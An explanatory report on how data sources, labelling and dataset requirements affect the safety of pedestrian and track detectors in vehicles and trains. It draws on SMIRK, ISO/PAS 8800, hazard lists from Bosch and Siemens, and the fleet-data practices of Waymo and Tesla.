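# Trustworthy data sources and data understanding in the safety of perception systems

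## How perception systems learn from data, and how bad data becomes a safety problem

A perception system is software that turns camera, radar or lidar signals (lidar measures distance with laser light) into a description of the surroundings, such as where people and vehicles are. Cars use it for emergency braking and automated driving, and train makers want it for driverless trains. Much of this software now uses deep neural networks, which are models with millions of adjustable numbers. These networks learn to recognise a pedestrian from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers collect images, label them with the correct answers and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs come close to those answers.

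Gaps and mistakes in the data can therefore carry over into how a vehicle behaves. Conventional safety work starts from assumptions that engineers state explicitly. In a learned system, according to the survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), many assumptions are implicit in the data, so the checking has to shift towards the data too. Two of the resulting concerns are that developers may take data from sources they have no good reason to trust, and that they may not understand what it contains.

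### One detector, from recording to braking

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, images and full safety argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, so anyone can trace how the data leads to a braking decision.

SMIRK's developers had to define its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. They deliberately kept it narrow: a single-lane asphalt road through open green country, clear weather with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian. Real streets are harder to specify. Developers can list weather types, road layouts and kinds of road user, but the combinations of lighting, colour and texture are practically endless. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns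 in Automated Driving Perception* that the recorded data has to supply the detail that the description leaves out. Railways face the same task. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), most of them at the train maker Alstom, name the operational design domain as one of three fields that need work before AI can be trusted, along with robustness and explainability. They report that strict rules still confine AI in rail to functions that are not safety-critical.

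The next step is to collect the images. For *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) drove through 31 cities in 12 European countries with a camera behind the windshield, recorded 53 hours of video and kept every 80th frame, or one every four seconds. SMIRK's developers generated their images in the simulator. Each of eight human figures crossed the road or moved along it in 616 combinations of speed, direction and position, which gave 4,928 scenarios. Another 100 scenarios used five plain shapes, such as cones and spheres, because a car should not brake hard for something that is not a person.

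Every image with a pedestrian needs a label, the answer attached to a training example. Here the label is a box around the person, and adding it is called annotation. For EuroCity Persons, annotators drew boxes by hand around more than 238,200 people, estimating the full outline where part of a body was hidden. SMIRK's simulator generates its pedestrians, so it can also output exactly which pixels belong to each one. Developers treat both kinds of label as correct during training and testing, and call them the ground truth even if some are wrong.

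The developers then divide the data into a training set to adjust the network, a validation set to choose its settings and a test set to measure the finished model. SMIRK's team trained and tuned on three figures (two men and a woman, in casual or office clothes) and tested on two others. A separate group of engineers did the final verification with the remaining three (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker). The team kept frames from the same video sequence together when separating training from validation images, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Splitting them would have caused data leakage, an overlap between training and test data that makes results look better than they should. Leakage can also happen gradually. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) warn in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that a team that repeatedly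 uses the same test set ends up tuning the network to it.

In the simulated car, the radar detects an object. If a collision is less than four seconds away, the latest camera image goes to the network, which outputs a box with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developers set the system to ignore boxes that score below 0.448, a cut-off that kept false alarms on the validation images within the permitted rate. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few rules reject physically impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes all these checks, the car brakes at full power.

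### Scoring the detector

A predicted box almost never fits the labelled box to the pixel, so developers measure their overlap with intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, which gives a value of 0.6. The usual threshold is 0.5, so this prediction counts as a match. If the predicted box were 20 pixels too far to the right, the value would fall to 0.33 and the prediction would not count as a match.

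A prediction that matches a labelled pedestrian is a true positive, and a prediction that matches nothing is a false positive. A labelled pedestrian whom no prediction matches is a false negative. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors, pairs the boxes in order of confidence, highest first, and then counts. The common scores are simple ratios of these counts:

- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)
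- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)
- Miss rate = false negatives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), or 1 minus recall

Suppose that a handful of images contains five labelled pedestrians and the detector outputs four boxes.

| Confidence of the box | Matches a pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
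| 0.60 | no | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With all four boxes, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and the miss rate is 0.4. A cut-off at 0.7 would remove the false alarm but also the detection of one real pedestrian, lowering recall to 0.4. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) defines as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each match here adds 0.2 to recall, so the area is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. For driving, according to *SecMLOps* (2026), researchers often prefer the log-average miss rate because a car can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms. This metric averages the miss rate over nine levels of false alarms, from one per hundred images to one per image.

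All these numbers are averages, which can hide poor performance in the cases that matter. On SMIRK's verification images, the network alone had 97.9% recall overall, but only 84% on the 1,031 images in which the pedestrian was entering or leaving the camera's view. Those 165 misses barely affect overall recall because there are more than 200,000 images in total, but a pedestrian cut off by the edge of the image is usually close to the car.

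Scores can also be too harsh. Willers and colleagues describe a car at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The error harms no one, but it counts as much as missing a person directly in front of the car. In SMIRK's tests, a prediction with too little overlap counted as a false positive even where braking would have been right. The choice of test cases also matters. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) calculate that automatic braking at 30 km/h needs about 22 metres, including processing time and a margin. The image subset researchers most often use as a benchmark selects people by the height of their box and how much of it is visible, and can leave out someone standing directly in front of the car.

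### How a fault in the data reaches the road

Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch trace the path from a development problem to dangerous driving using the terms of ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. A problem in development leaves a weakness in the network, which has no effect until some condition triggers it and the network gives a wrong output. A wrong output does not always make the vehicle do something dangerous. For example, if a network was never trained on one type of stop sign but mistakes it for another sign with the same meaning, the car still stops.

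Suppose a team wants to retrain SMIRK's detector for real streets and starts with a large public dataset because it is free. SMIRK's data requirements call for images taken from a vehicle, in the format of the car's sensor and from its mounting position. A public dataset may not meet these requirements, and its size does not make up for that. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces a dataset of infrared and ordinary road images, trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on others. Detectors trained on LLVIP, which is far larger than most of the other datasets, did poorly on the rest. These results are preliminary, and testing more kinds of network might change the ranking. Still, a team that took its test images from the same dataset as its training images would miss the problem, because both would share the same peculiarities. The team would first see it in traffic, when the detector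 gave a confidence score too low to trigger the brake.

Missing labels harm training because the standard procedure treats any region without a box as an example of background, as *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) explains. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian, the detector is therefore trained to treat that person as background. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, try to correct this by changing how training treats suspicious background regions. Such omissions occur in practice, and *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) looks for pedestrians who appear in the images of KITTI, an established driving dataset, but not in its original labels. In a test set, missing labels also corrupt the score, because a detector that finds an unlabelled pedestrian is given a false positive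 while one that misses the pedestrian is not penalised.

A team can also misread labels that are perfectly correct. EuroCity Persons labels wheelchair users as "rider", along with cyclists and motorcyclists. If a team assumes that "pedestrian" covers everyone on the pavement and keeps only that class, it removes the boxes of all wheelchair users without noticing. Training then treats wheelchair users as background. If the team filters its test set in the same way, the test cannot count any wheelchair users the system misses.

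Finally, a situation may be missing from the data altogether. Before EuroCity Persons, the main datasets of people seen from vehicles (Caltech, KITTI, CityPersons and Tsinghua-Daimler) contained only dry roads by day. A detector trained on them would first encounter wet roads and darkness in service. In a smaller example, none of the three figures in SMIRK's training images wore work clothes. The detector still missed the construction worker in only 54 of more than 67,000 images. Adding the second network, which guards against false alarms by rejecting images unlike the training data, raised the misses to 2,600. For the businesswoman, misses rose only from 74 to 87. Unfamiliar clothing is the likely reason, though Borg and colleagues do not single it out. The system still met its requirements. It braked in all 25 driving tests with pedestrians, four of them with the worker, and avoided a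 collision in 23.

Absence does not always do harm. SMIRK's training images contained no children either, and within 80 metres the whole system found 99.4% of them.

A missed pedestrian is more dangerous when no driver can step in. SMIRK's developers rated the hazard as very severe but controllable, since a driver can still brake, whereas they judged unnecessary braking to be nearly uncontrollable. Braun and colleagues likewise consider a detection rate of about 90% acceptable for driver assistance, provided that false alarms are close to zero. That allowance for missed pedestrians does not apply to vehicles without a driver.

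### Where the two concerns come from

Developers of safety-critical systems write an assurance case, which is a structured, reviewable argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of an assurance case from the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, which also requires the argument to state its assumptions. SMIRK's case follows a method from the University of York. It covers only one pedestrian on an empty road, but has 34 items, including data requirements, a log of how the team generated the images, and test results.

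An argument of this kind needs a list of what could go wrong. Willers and colleagues, also at Bosch, published an influential list of nine safety concerns in 2020. Several are about data: a dataset may represent the real world poorly, test and training data may overlap, labels may be bad, and rare critical situations may be missing from the dataset. The list has no entry for where the data came from or whether the developers understood it.

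Those entries appear in *AI Hazard Management* (2023), by Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich. *AI Hazard Management* lists 24 "AI hazards" collected from the literature and defines them as root causes that stop a system from doing what its makers intend. Hazard 7 is the choice of an untrustworthy data source. The paper calls a trustworthy source a first prerequisite for data quality, especially when the data comes from third parties, and cites a technical specification on testing AI systems. Hazard 8 is lack of data understanding. Citing a technical report on bias and a survey of data problems in machine learning, the paper says that developers who do not correctly understand their data cannot avoid its shortcomings or build the system best suited to its purpose. Hazard 7 belongs to the stage of collecting and preparing data, while hazard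 8 extends into the design of the model.

Both definitions are short. Neither gives a test for when a source deserves trust or when understanding is sufficient.

The Bosch group revised its own list at about the same time. In a paper first circulated in 2023, Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen concerns in four categories: the open world, data and its preparation, the characteristics of neural networks, and evaluation. The data category includes leakage, label quality, bias and mismatch between datasets. The list still has no entry for data understanding or for provenance, the record of where data came from, who handled it and what was done to it. The Bosch and Siemens lists differ partly because they have different purposes. The Bosch lists describe what can be wrong with a network and its data, while the Siemens list also includes the human decisions behind them.

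Schnitzer and colleagues sort hazards by how a team can deal with them. Incorrect labels, insufficient representation and data poisoning (deliberately inserting or altering training data to change what a model learns) are technical, because a team can choose a metric and set a limit. Discrimination and privacy are socio-technical, because choosing a metric for them requires social judgement. Hazards 7 and 8 are procedural, because they arise from what people in the project decide and do. A team cannot measure a decision directly, but it can measure the consequences, for instance by testing a model on data from elsewhere. However, a good score does not establish that the choice of source was sound.

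They therefore propose a qualitative check. Whoever made the decision writes down the reasons, and a second person judges whether the document is correct and makes sense. Their 2024 follow-up paper describes a method for turning concerns into checkable requirements. In its example of a poor model design, the requirement is approval by a set number of independent experts.

There is little evidence that such a review works for these two hazards. Schnitzer and colleagues tried the 2023 framework on a fault detector for power grids, in four hours of interviews with its lead data scientist and domain expert. They worked through four hazards, but neither the data source nor data understanding was among them. SMIRK is a closer example. Reviewers inspected its data specification and system requirements line by line, first alone and then in a meeting. Inspecting the requirements led the team to add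 two more, requiring the detector to identify pedestrians regardless of size and regardless of appearance. The reviewers came from the project's partner organisations, so they were not outsiders.

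## The case for specifying a dataset and proving that it fits

Reviewers need criteria for judging a choice of data. For a brake disc, a drawing specifies the diameter, thickness and permitted error, and a disc outside those limits goes back to the supplier. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a pedestrian, because it would have to list endless shapes and colours to cover an adult in a raincoat, a child behind a pushchair and a man carrying a mattress.

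In their 2024 study of a driverless train, Schnitzer and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for this difference between what a system should do and what its specification states. They trace the gap to the variety of the system's surroundings and to the numbers inside a trained network, which are often too complex for people to follow. Testing alone cannot close the gap, because a cautious test plan would need impractically many samples.

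If nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like, the labelled images serve as the specification. They are also the last item in the process that a person can read. A reviewer can see that a bounding box is in the wrong place but learns nothing from reading millions of network weights. Safety engineers therefore conclude that the data should be treated like any other safety-related part, with written requirements, a check against them and a record of every change. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2025) apply the principle that "changing anything changes everything" in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*. For example, replacing a tenth of the training images produces a different detector even if the code stays the same.

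Faulty data was a safety problem long before machine learning. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2025), a professional network, lists accidents in which data errors or misuse played a part. Aircraft tried to take off from the wrong runway, ships ran aground and patients received too much radiation. The SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* recommends that engineers treat data as a "first-class citizen" in safety analysis, alongside hardware and software. It also includes a questionnaire for assessing how well a supplier manages data, which helps engineers judge whether to trust a source.

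### The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) brought this view to the car industry with *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning electronics. According to its introduction, it does not prescribe detailed requirements because AI has too many uses in vehicles and the technology changes too fast. Each project has to build its own assurance argument instead.

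The rules for data are therefore about process. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, lists them. A team must define a lifecycle for its datasets and analyse the datasets for shortcomings that could break a safety requirement. It must then write dataset requirements that prevent those shortcomings or reduce their effect. Each dataset requirement must be traceable to a safety requirement of the AI system.

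The lifecycle has six phases. For example, a team building emergency braking for town streets by day and night starts with dataset requirements, which it derives from the safety requirements and the operational design domain. The dataset must include people after dark because the car must brake for them. In the design phase, the team decides how to get these images, whether by driving at night, simulating night scenes or altering daytime images. It also decides what to record about each image, such as weather and location, and how to divide the images between training and testing. In the implementation phase, the team collects and labels the data.

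The next steps are verification, which checks whether the dataset meets its written requirements, and validation, which checks whether it serves its purpose. A dataset may contain every night image its requirements call for and still produce a detector that misses people under orange street lamps, because the requirements did not include street lamps. Maintenance continues for as long as the cars are on the road. The team watches for signs that real conditions no longer match the data, such as falling confidence scores or camera images unlike those in the training set, and revises the dataset when it finds them.

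ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends a safety analysis of the requirements, the design and the implementation. Abbaspour and colleagues describe four established methods that engineers can adapt to data. In a hazard and operability study, reviewers apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each feature of the dataset to find problems such as no pedestrians at night, fewer children than adults, or the wrong class for wheelchair users. Fault tree analysis starts from a hazard, such as a missed pedestrian, and works back to possible causes in the data. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from a failure, such as a labelling error, and works forward to its consequences. System-theoretic process analysis looks for hazards that arise from interactions between parts that each work as intended. The guidewords depend on expert judgement, and fault tree analysis can only start from a hazard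 that someone has already identified, so the reviewers' understanding of the data limits the quality of the analysis.

ISO has begun to replace the document. On 10 February 2026, it marked the document for revision and registered proposals for a Part 1 and a Part 2 (ISO, 2026). Both became projects for full international standards on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts will set more detailed requirements for particular methods, including machine learning. As of December 2026, ISO has published none of these parts, so car makers still use the 2024 edition.

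### Nine properties of a dataset

ISO/PAS 8800 names nine properties that make "good data" something a team can check. The questions in the table follow the criteria Abbaspour and colleagues used to score existing datasets. The pedestrian examples are illustrations.

| Property | Question | How pedestrian data could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Do the labels follow a written rule, and how often are they wrong? | Some annotators draw boxes around whole bodies, others only around the visible parts. |
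| Completeness | Does the data cover all the required conditions, with no missing entries? | The car will drive at night, but every image shows daylight. |
| Correctness | Does the data match the real scene? | The lidar lags behind the camera, so a walking person appears in two places. |
| Independence | Do the training and test sets have separate origins? | Both sets contain frames of the same person crossing the same street. |
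| Integrity | Has storage or processing damaged the data? | A file conversion deletes the boxes from one day's recordings. |
| Representativeness | Do the proportions suit the operational design domain? | The cars will pass schools, but the images show few children. |
| Temporality | Is the data still up to date? | The recordings predate electric scooters. |
| Traceability | Can the team reconstruct which data it used, and how? | Nobody knows which version of the labels trained the current model. |
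| Verifiability | Can someone check the data objectively? | A requirement asks for "enough" images at dusk and gives no number. |

Some of these properties conflict. In Hawkins's traffic-sign example, the developers want equal numbers of every sign in the training data so that the network learns the rare ones. Such a dataset does not represent real roads, where some signs are far more common than others. Hawkins therefore applies the rule to the development data but advises against balancing the verification data. Similarly, a team may want many wheelchair users in the training data, but if it measures performance on the same artificial mix, it learns little about how often the car will fail in town.

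Abbaspour and colleagues checked how much evidence the publishers of well-known driving datasets give for each property. KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset all document correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability. The evidence for accuracy, completeness and representativeness is only partial, because the publications give no measured rate of label errors and no targets for coverage. They found no evidence of independence for nuScenes or Waymo. This omission matters because Lilja and colleagues, whom they cite, found that nuScenes and another dataset, Argoverse 2, include the same places in their training and test sets. Methods for mapping roads from sensor data scored significantly lower once the researchers used separate locations for training and testing.

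This scoring measures documentation, so a dataset with a low mark may still be good. But a team that downloads one cannot complete its assurance case from the publisher's documentation, and would have to sample the labels and count the errors itself.

The nine properties do not include trust in the source. Traceability lets a team reconstruct what it did with the data, and integrity guards against corruption, but a team could satisfy both with data from a careless or dishonest supplier. Abbaspour and colleagues leave protecting datasets from attack and unauthorised changes for future research.

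### From a missed stop sign to a set of images

Hawkins considers a camera that reads traffic signs on British roads and traces one hazard, a car failing to stop at a stop sign, down to the data.

The vehicle's safety engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They use the number of stop signs on such a journey to work out the acceptable probability of missing any one of them. Each sign appears in many camera frames, so the car can miss it in a few and still respond safely. The engineers estimate how many detections the car needs before it can safely act, and how far from the sign it must start braking at top speed on a bad surface. They therefore require the network to detect stop signs in the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections and set a maximum position error of 1.2 metres.

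The developers then translate these requirements into a score for the network. Hawkins chooses mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over the object classes, and sets a minimum of 0.90. The network must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The data must therefore include samples of every viable combination of those conditions.

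That property is measurable but demanding. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and the other three conditions have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations. If all of them were viable and each of the 43 classes of sign in the example needed one sample per combination, the total would be 74,304 samples. The example has about 52,000 images. The requirement may still be achievable, because many combinations will not occur in reality and an image can show more than one sign, but someone has to decide which combinations are viable.

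Checking the data against the requirements revealed several problems. There were too few images of heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones. The images come from Germany, so the team had to remove signs that do not apply on British roads, but Hawkins describes no step for adding British signs that Germany lacks. Another requirement is that the dataset contain equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations. Warnings about particular kinds of wildlife were too rare, so the team merged them into one class. This balanced the classes, but the dataset still does not meet the requirement as written. The merger may be harmless, since a driver slows down for deer and cattle alike. Because the requirement is in writing, an outside reviewer can at least see the departure and ask for a reason.

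The Qualcomm framework applies the same approach to pedestrians. One sample requirement is at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all fully annotated. In one test case, a dataset of 11,000 images fails because only 9,500 are annotated. This check is useful for finding images that were never annotated, but it would not find a labelled image in which the annotator overlooked one person in a crowd.

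Another sample requirement allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden. In its test cases, 70.0% passes and 70.1% fails. A simulator can be this precise because it can count pixels. On real images, annotators have to estimate the outline of the hidden part of the body, and nobody can do that to a tenth of a percentage point. If, to meet the limit, a team deletes the labels of people who are more than 70% hidden but keeps the images, it also trains the network to ignore a person who is just emerging from behind a parked van.

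Abbaspour and colleagues do not derive either number. They ask reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operational design domain, but show no calculation that reviewers could use to confirm it.

### Label requirements for a driverless train

Schnitzer and colleagues examine one property in more detail, the accuracy of labels. Their example comes from safe.trAIn, a German research project that aims to build a safety case for a driverless regional train. One component finds the track in camera images by classifying every pixel as track or not track. Its labels are masks in which an annotator has marked the track pixels.

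Their method starts from a concern, here inaccurate labels, and splits it into goals. For each goal, they set what they call verifiable requirements, which must be answerable with yes or no. They want to control random errors and eliminate systematic ones, which are more likely to teach the network a wrong pattern.

To be sound, a labelling process must follow established quality guidelines, and its annotators must pass a test on them. Clear definitions matter even for something as simple as a railway track. If one annotator marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track structure, their masks will disagree in every image, even if both work carefully.

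The goal of measuring accuracy also leads to two requirements. A human inspector must review more than a stated percentage of the labels. The team must also find out how much inaccurate labels would harm the model, and for this Schnitzer and colleagues propose an experiment. The team takes a set of images with accurate masks and makes a copy in which it deliberately spoils the masks, for instance by widening them. It trains the same kind of model on each version and tests both models on separate images with accurate masks. The requirement is

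|P(accurate) − P(inaccurate)| ≤ ε

where P is each model's score on the test images and ε is a limit that the team has set beforehand. The score is the mean intersection over union, here the overlap between the predicted and the true track pixels. Suppose that the model with accurate labels scores 0.91 and the model with spoiled labels 0.88. The difference is 0.03, which passes if ε is 0.05 and fails if it is 0.02.

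The remaining goal is to catch inaccurate labels automatically. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest confident learning, a statistical technique that estimates how a dataset's labels relate to the true ones to identify those that are probably wrong. Any image whose estimated label accuracy falls below a cut-off must go back to an annotator or be removed from the dataset. A separate model makes the estimate, and a poor model will flag the wrong images.

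Schnitzer and colleagues propose the comparison of the two models but report no results from it. The comparison tests how sensitive the model is to one kind of error, so a pass does not establish that the real labels are accurate, and the team still needs the human inspection for that. The result applies to the train's own model only if all the models share the same architecture and training set-up. The datasets must also match in other respects, such as the share of images in rain.

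The experiment also needs a set of labels that the team already trusts. If annotators follow a guideline to mark only the rails, but the train's other software needs the whole track marked, the "accurate" masks and the test masks will be wrong in the same way. The experiment would not reveal this error, so someone who knows what the masks are for has to notice it.

### Who sets the thresholds

Schnitzer and colleagues deliberately set no values in the train study for the percentage of labels to inspect, the limit ε or the cut-off for suspicious images, as in their tests of synthetic data. The track detector is one of many components, and it may not be obvious how a small loss of overlap affects the safety of the whole train. A universal threshold could create false confidence. The researchers want a team of safety, AI and railway experts to choose the values for each project and record in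 the assurance case why the evidence is adequate.

A sceptic could object that the approach is meant to replace trust in the developers with measurement, but still relies on that trust because the developers' own experts choose the pass mark.

All safety engineering involves judgement. In Hawkins's example, somebody has to decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. Engineers can use braking distances and frame rates to turn that decision into a detection requirement of 80 metres and 95% of frames. The next step, to a mean average precision of 0.90, is less exact because that score combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes, and Hawkins notes that the developers must justify the figure. Neither Hawkins nor Abbaspour and colleagues have a formula that turns a detection rate into a number of rainy images. Physics connects a brake disc's thickness to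 stopping distance, but expert judgement has to supply the very numbers that are supposed to show that a dataset is good enough.

This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because there are two safeguards. Schnitzer and colleagues require the team to fix its thresholds in advance, which stops it from relaxing them after seeing the results. Hawkins adds a test on verification data assembled by people who had no part in the development. They include extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in poor light. In the example, the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. If the developers had underestimated how many foggy training images they needed, this test could have exposed the mistake, but only for conditions that the outsiders thought to include.

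Experience with such methods is still limited. SCSC (2022) revised its assurance objectives for autonomous systems, which cover data among other things, after several projects had used them. It still described their justification as much stronger in theory than in practice, and did not consider them "proven through use". Schnitzer and colleagues caution that, in their own method, breaking a concern into goals can lose part of it, and that meeting all the goals gives no estimate of how likely the train is to cause harm.

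The approach is strongest against failures that somebody has foreseen. A team that writes down "people after dark" will notice if its images all show daylight. The approach is much weaker against a misunderstanding in the requirements themselves. A team that filters wheelchair users out of its EuroCity Persons labels could still pass checks that the dataset has 10,000 images, a box around everyone in the class "pedestrian", and nobody more than 70% hidden.

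## The case for scale and feedback, and the case for judging results on the road

Companies with large fleets often argue that written requirements have gaps because nobody can specify the world in advance. They say developers should therefore record as much driving as they can, find where the software fails in traffic, and retrain it on those failures.

Supporters of a third view say that if a car injures fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, that is the evidence that counts, whatever its training data looked like.

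Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, makes both arguments. It holds a qualified version of each, because it also reviews each major change before deploying it in its cars.

### Why some developers let the road decide

The industry once built separate models to find pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a few large models work better. With enough driving data, they learn what is relevant from the data instead of relying on "brittle human priors", the assumptions that engineers build in by hand.

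Engineers in the Swedish car industry have also run into the limits of specification. For *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at three car makers, a supplier and an annotation company. A safety engineer said that the team does not fully know the operational design domain at the start. The team repeatedly tests the function and excludes the conditions that the function cannot handle. An interviewee at the annotation company asked how anyone could tell whether a dataset had enough variety of children, not just enough children.

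If people learn what they need only by building the system, their requirements will always come somewhat late. Heyn and colleagues instead treat vague specifications as a fault that companies should fix, partly because a car maker can hardly order data or labels from a supplier without saying what it wants.

### The data flywheel, step by step

Abbaspour and colleagues describe a data flywheel as a pipeline that finds wrong predictions and labelling errors in vehicles already in service, sends them back for new labels, retrains the model and releases it again. For example, a car's detector might struggle with a man pushing a wheeled bin along the edge of a road at dusk.

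1. A trigger flags the event. It could be a sudden drop in the network's confidence, hard braking, or a lidar signal from a spot where the camera network reports nothing. One team in the Swedish interviews uses the network's own estimate of its uncertainty to decide what data to select next.
2. One scene is too little to train on, so the developers search their recordings for similar ones. An interviewee described checking how many examples of each class the dataset held and how this affected accuracy, then asking the data selection team to look for more of certain classes. Vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, can now do some of the selecting.
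3. Annotators or automatic labelling models mark the man and the bin in each scene.
4. The developers add the new scenes to the training set and retrain the network.
5. They run regression tests, which check that the new network still copes with the scenes that the old one handled. Training on bins may have made it worse at pushchairs.
6. If the tests and the release review go well, the company sends the new version to its cars, where the triggers start catching whatever it still gets wrong.

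Abbaspour and colleagues start their version of the cycle with dataset requirements and link it to ISO/PAS 8800. A company can therefore both run a flywheel and write specifications. The two camps disagree about whether the flywheel or the specifications should determine what goes into the dataset.

### Waymo's loops and Tesla's fleet

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the driving software practises in a simulator, where it receives rewards and penalties for its actions. In the outer loop, a model called the Critic flags poor behaviour in the logs of real journeys. Waymo then generates a better response to each event, trains the software on it and tests the result in the simulator, where the Critic checks the fix. The new version goes on the road only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo's 2026 account adds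 that riders and local communities also report problems, and that automatic labelling models categorise the data.

This loop mainly corrects driving, whereas the loop Abbaspour and colleagues describe corrects labels and predictions. The Critic will most easily detect that the software has overlooked a pedestrian if the car then does something wrong.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to *Safety Impact*, the company's page of mileage and crash data. Almost 90% of those miles were in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of people driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds the mileage in those recordings.

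Tesla has many more miles, but they come from cars sold with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that steers and brakes and requires an attentive driver. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for its requests for regulatory exemptions, lists nearly 2 billion supervised miles for 2025 alone. Carscoops reported that the total had passed 10 billion by May 2026, from a fleet of more than a million cars.

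Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, calls the stream from these cars a "Niagara Falls of data". According to Teslarati, it amounts to 500 years of driving every day. Most of that must be ordinary manual driving, because 2 billion miles a year at an average of 30 mph comes to only about 21 years a day. Tesla filters the stream for the most valuable training samples, so the mileage is a poor guide to the size of the training set.

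The two companies also disagree about which miles are most informative, and each favours the kind it has. Waymo maintains that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace miles the car drives unsupervised, because a human at the wheel may unconsciously make a novel situation easier. A supervisor who slows down early for a confusing junction may prevent an accident, but then nobody learns what the software would have done. Tesla's fleet covers every class of road, while Waymo's published record comes from five urban areas.

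Tesla's target for safe driving without supervision was 10 billion miles, and Electrek reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had earlier suggested that 6 billion would be enough. Because the target rose by two-thirds, it looks more like a guess than a calculation, and neither total establishes that the fleet has encountered the situations that matter.

### Many cheap labels or fewer good ones

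Supporters of scale also have an argument from cost. All the people whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed agreed that the cost of annotation rises exponentially with its quality but only linearly with its quantity. In symbols, the cost of labelling N images at quality level q would be roughly

cost = N × c × kᵠ

where c is the price of the most basic label and k is the factor by which each further level of quality multiplies that price. The interviewees gave no values. If a basic label cost €1 and each level doubled the price, a budget of €100,000 would buy 100,000 basic labels, 50,000 at the next level and only 12,500 at the third level above basic. A team with a fixed budget therefore pays for precision by giving up a growing share of its images.

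The interviewees described a balance between more images and better labels. They thought that a model improves with either, but one said that the returns diminish at some point, and another said that a team with better labels may need less data. The exponential curve explains only why the last steps of quality are so expensive. It would favour quantity if more images always helped as much as better labels, and the interviewees were not sure that they do.

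Some annotation errors matter more than others. One interviewee worried less about boxes a few pixels out of place than about hundreds of annotators interpreting the instructions differently and giving the same kind of object different classes in different images. At a workshop with 25 people from the industry, participants voted consistency the most pressing problem in annotation. Buying more labels does not solve this problem and may make it worse if more people do the work. Clearer instructions could solve it, which is another argument for specification.

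The interviews took place between December 2021 and April 2022. Automatic labelling has since become more common and has probably changed the prices, though its mistakes also add costs. The interviews are still good evidence of how these engineers saw the trade-off, but they do not provide a measured cost curve.

### The crash record of driverless cars

People want a car that does not hurt anyone, and average precision and label counts are only proxies for that. Waymo points out that researchers judged earlier inventions, such as electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking, by changes in crash rates, and it applies the same reasoning to its own software. The company argues that its cars' crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers if the cars could not handle many of the difficult situations that people meet in a lifetime of driving.

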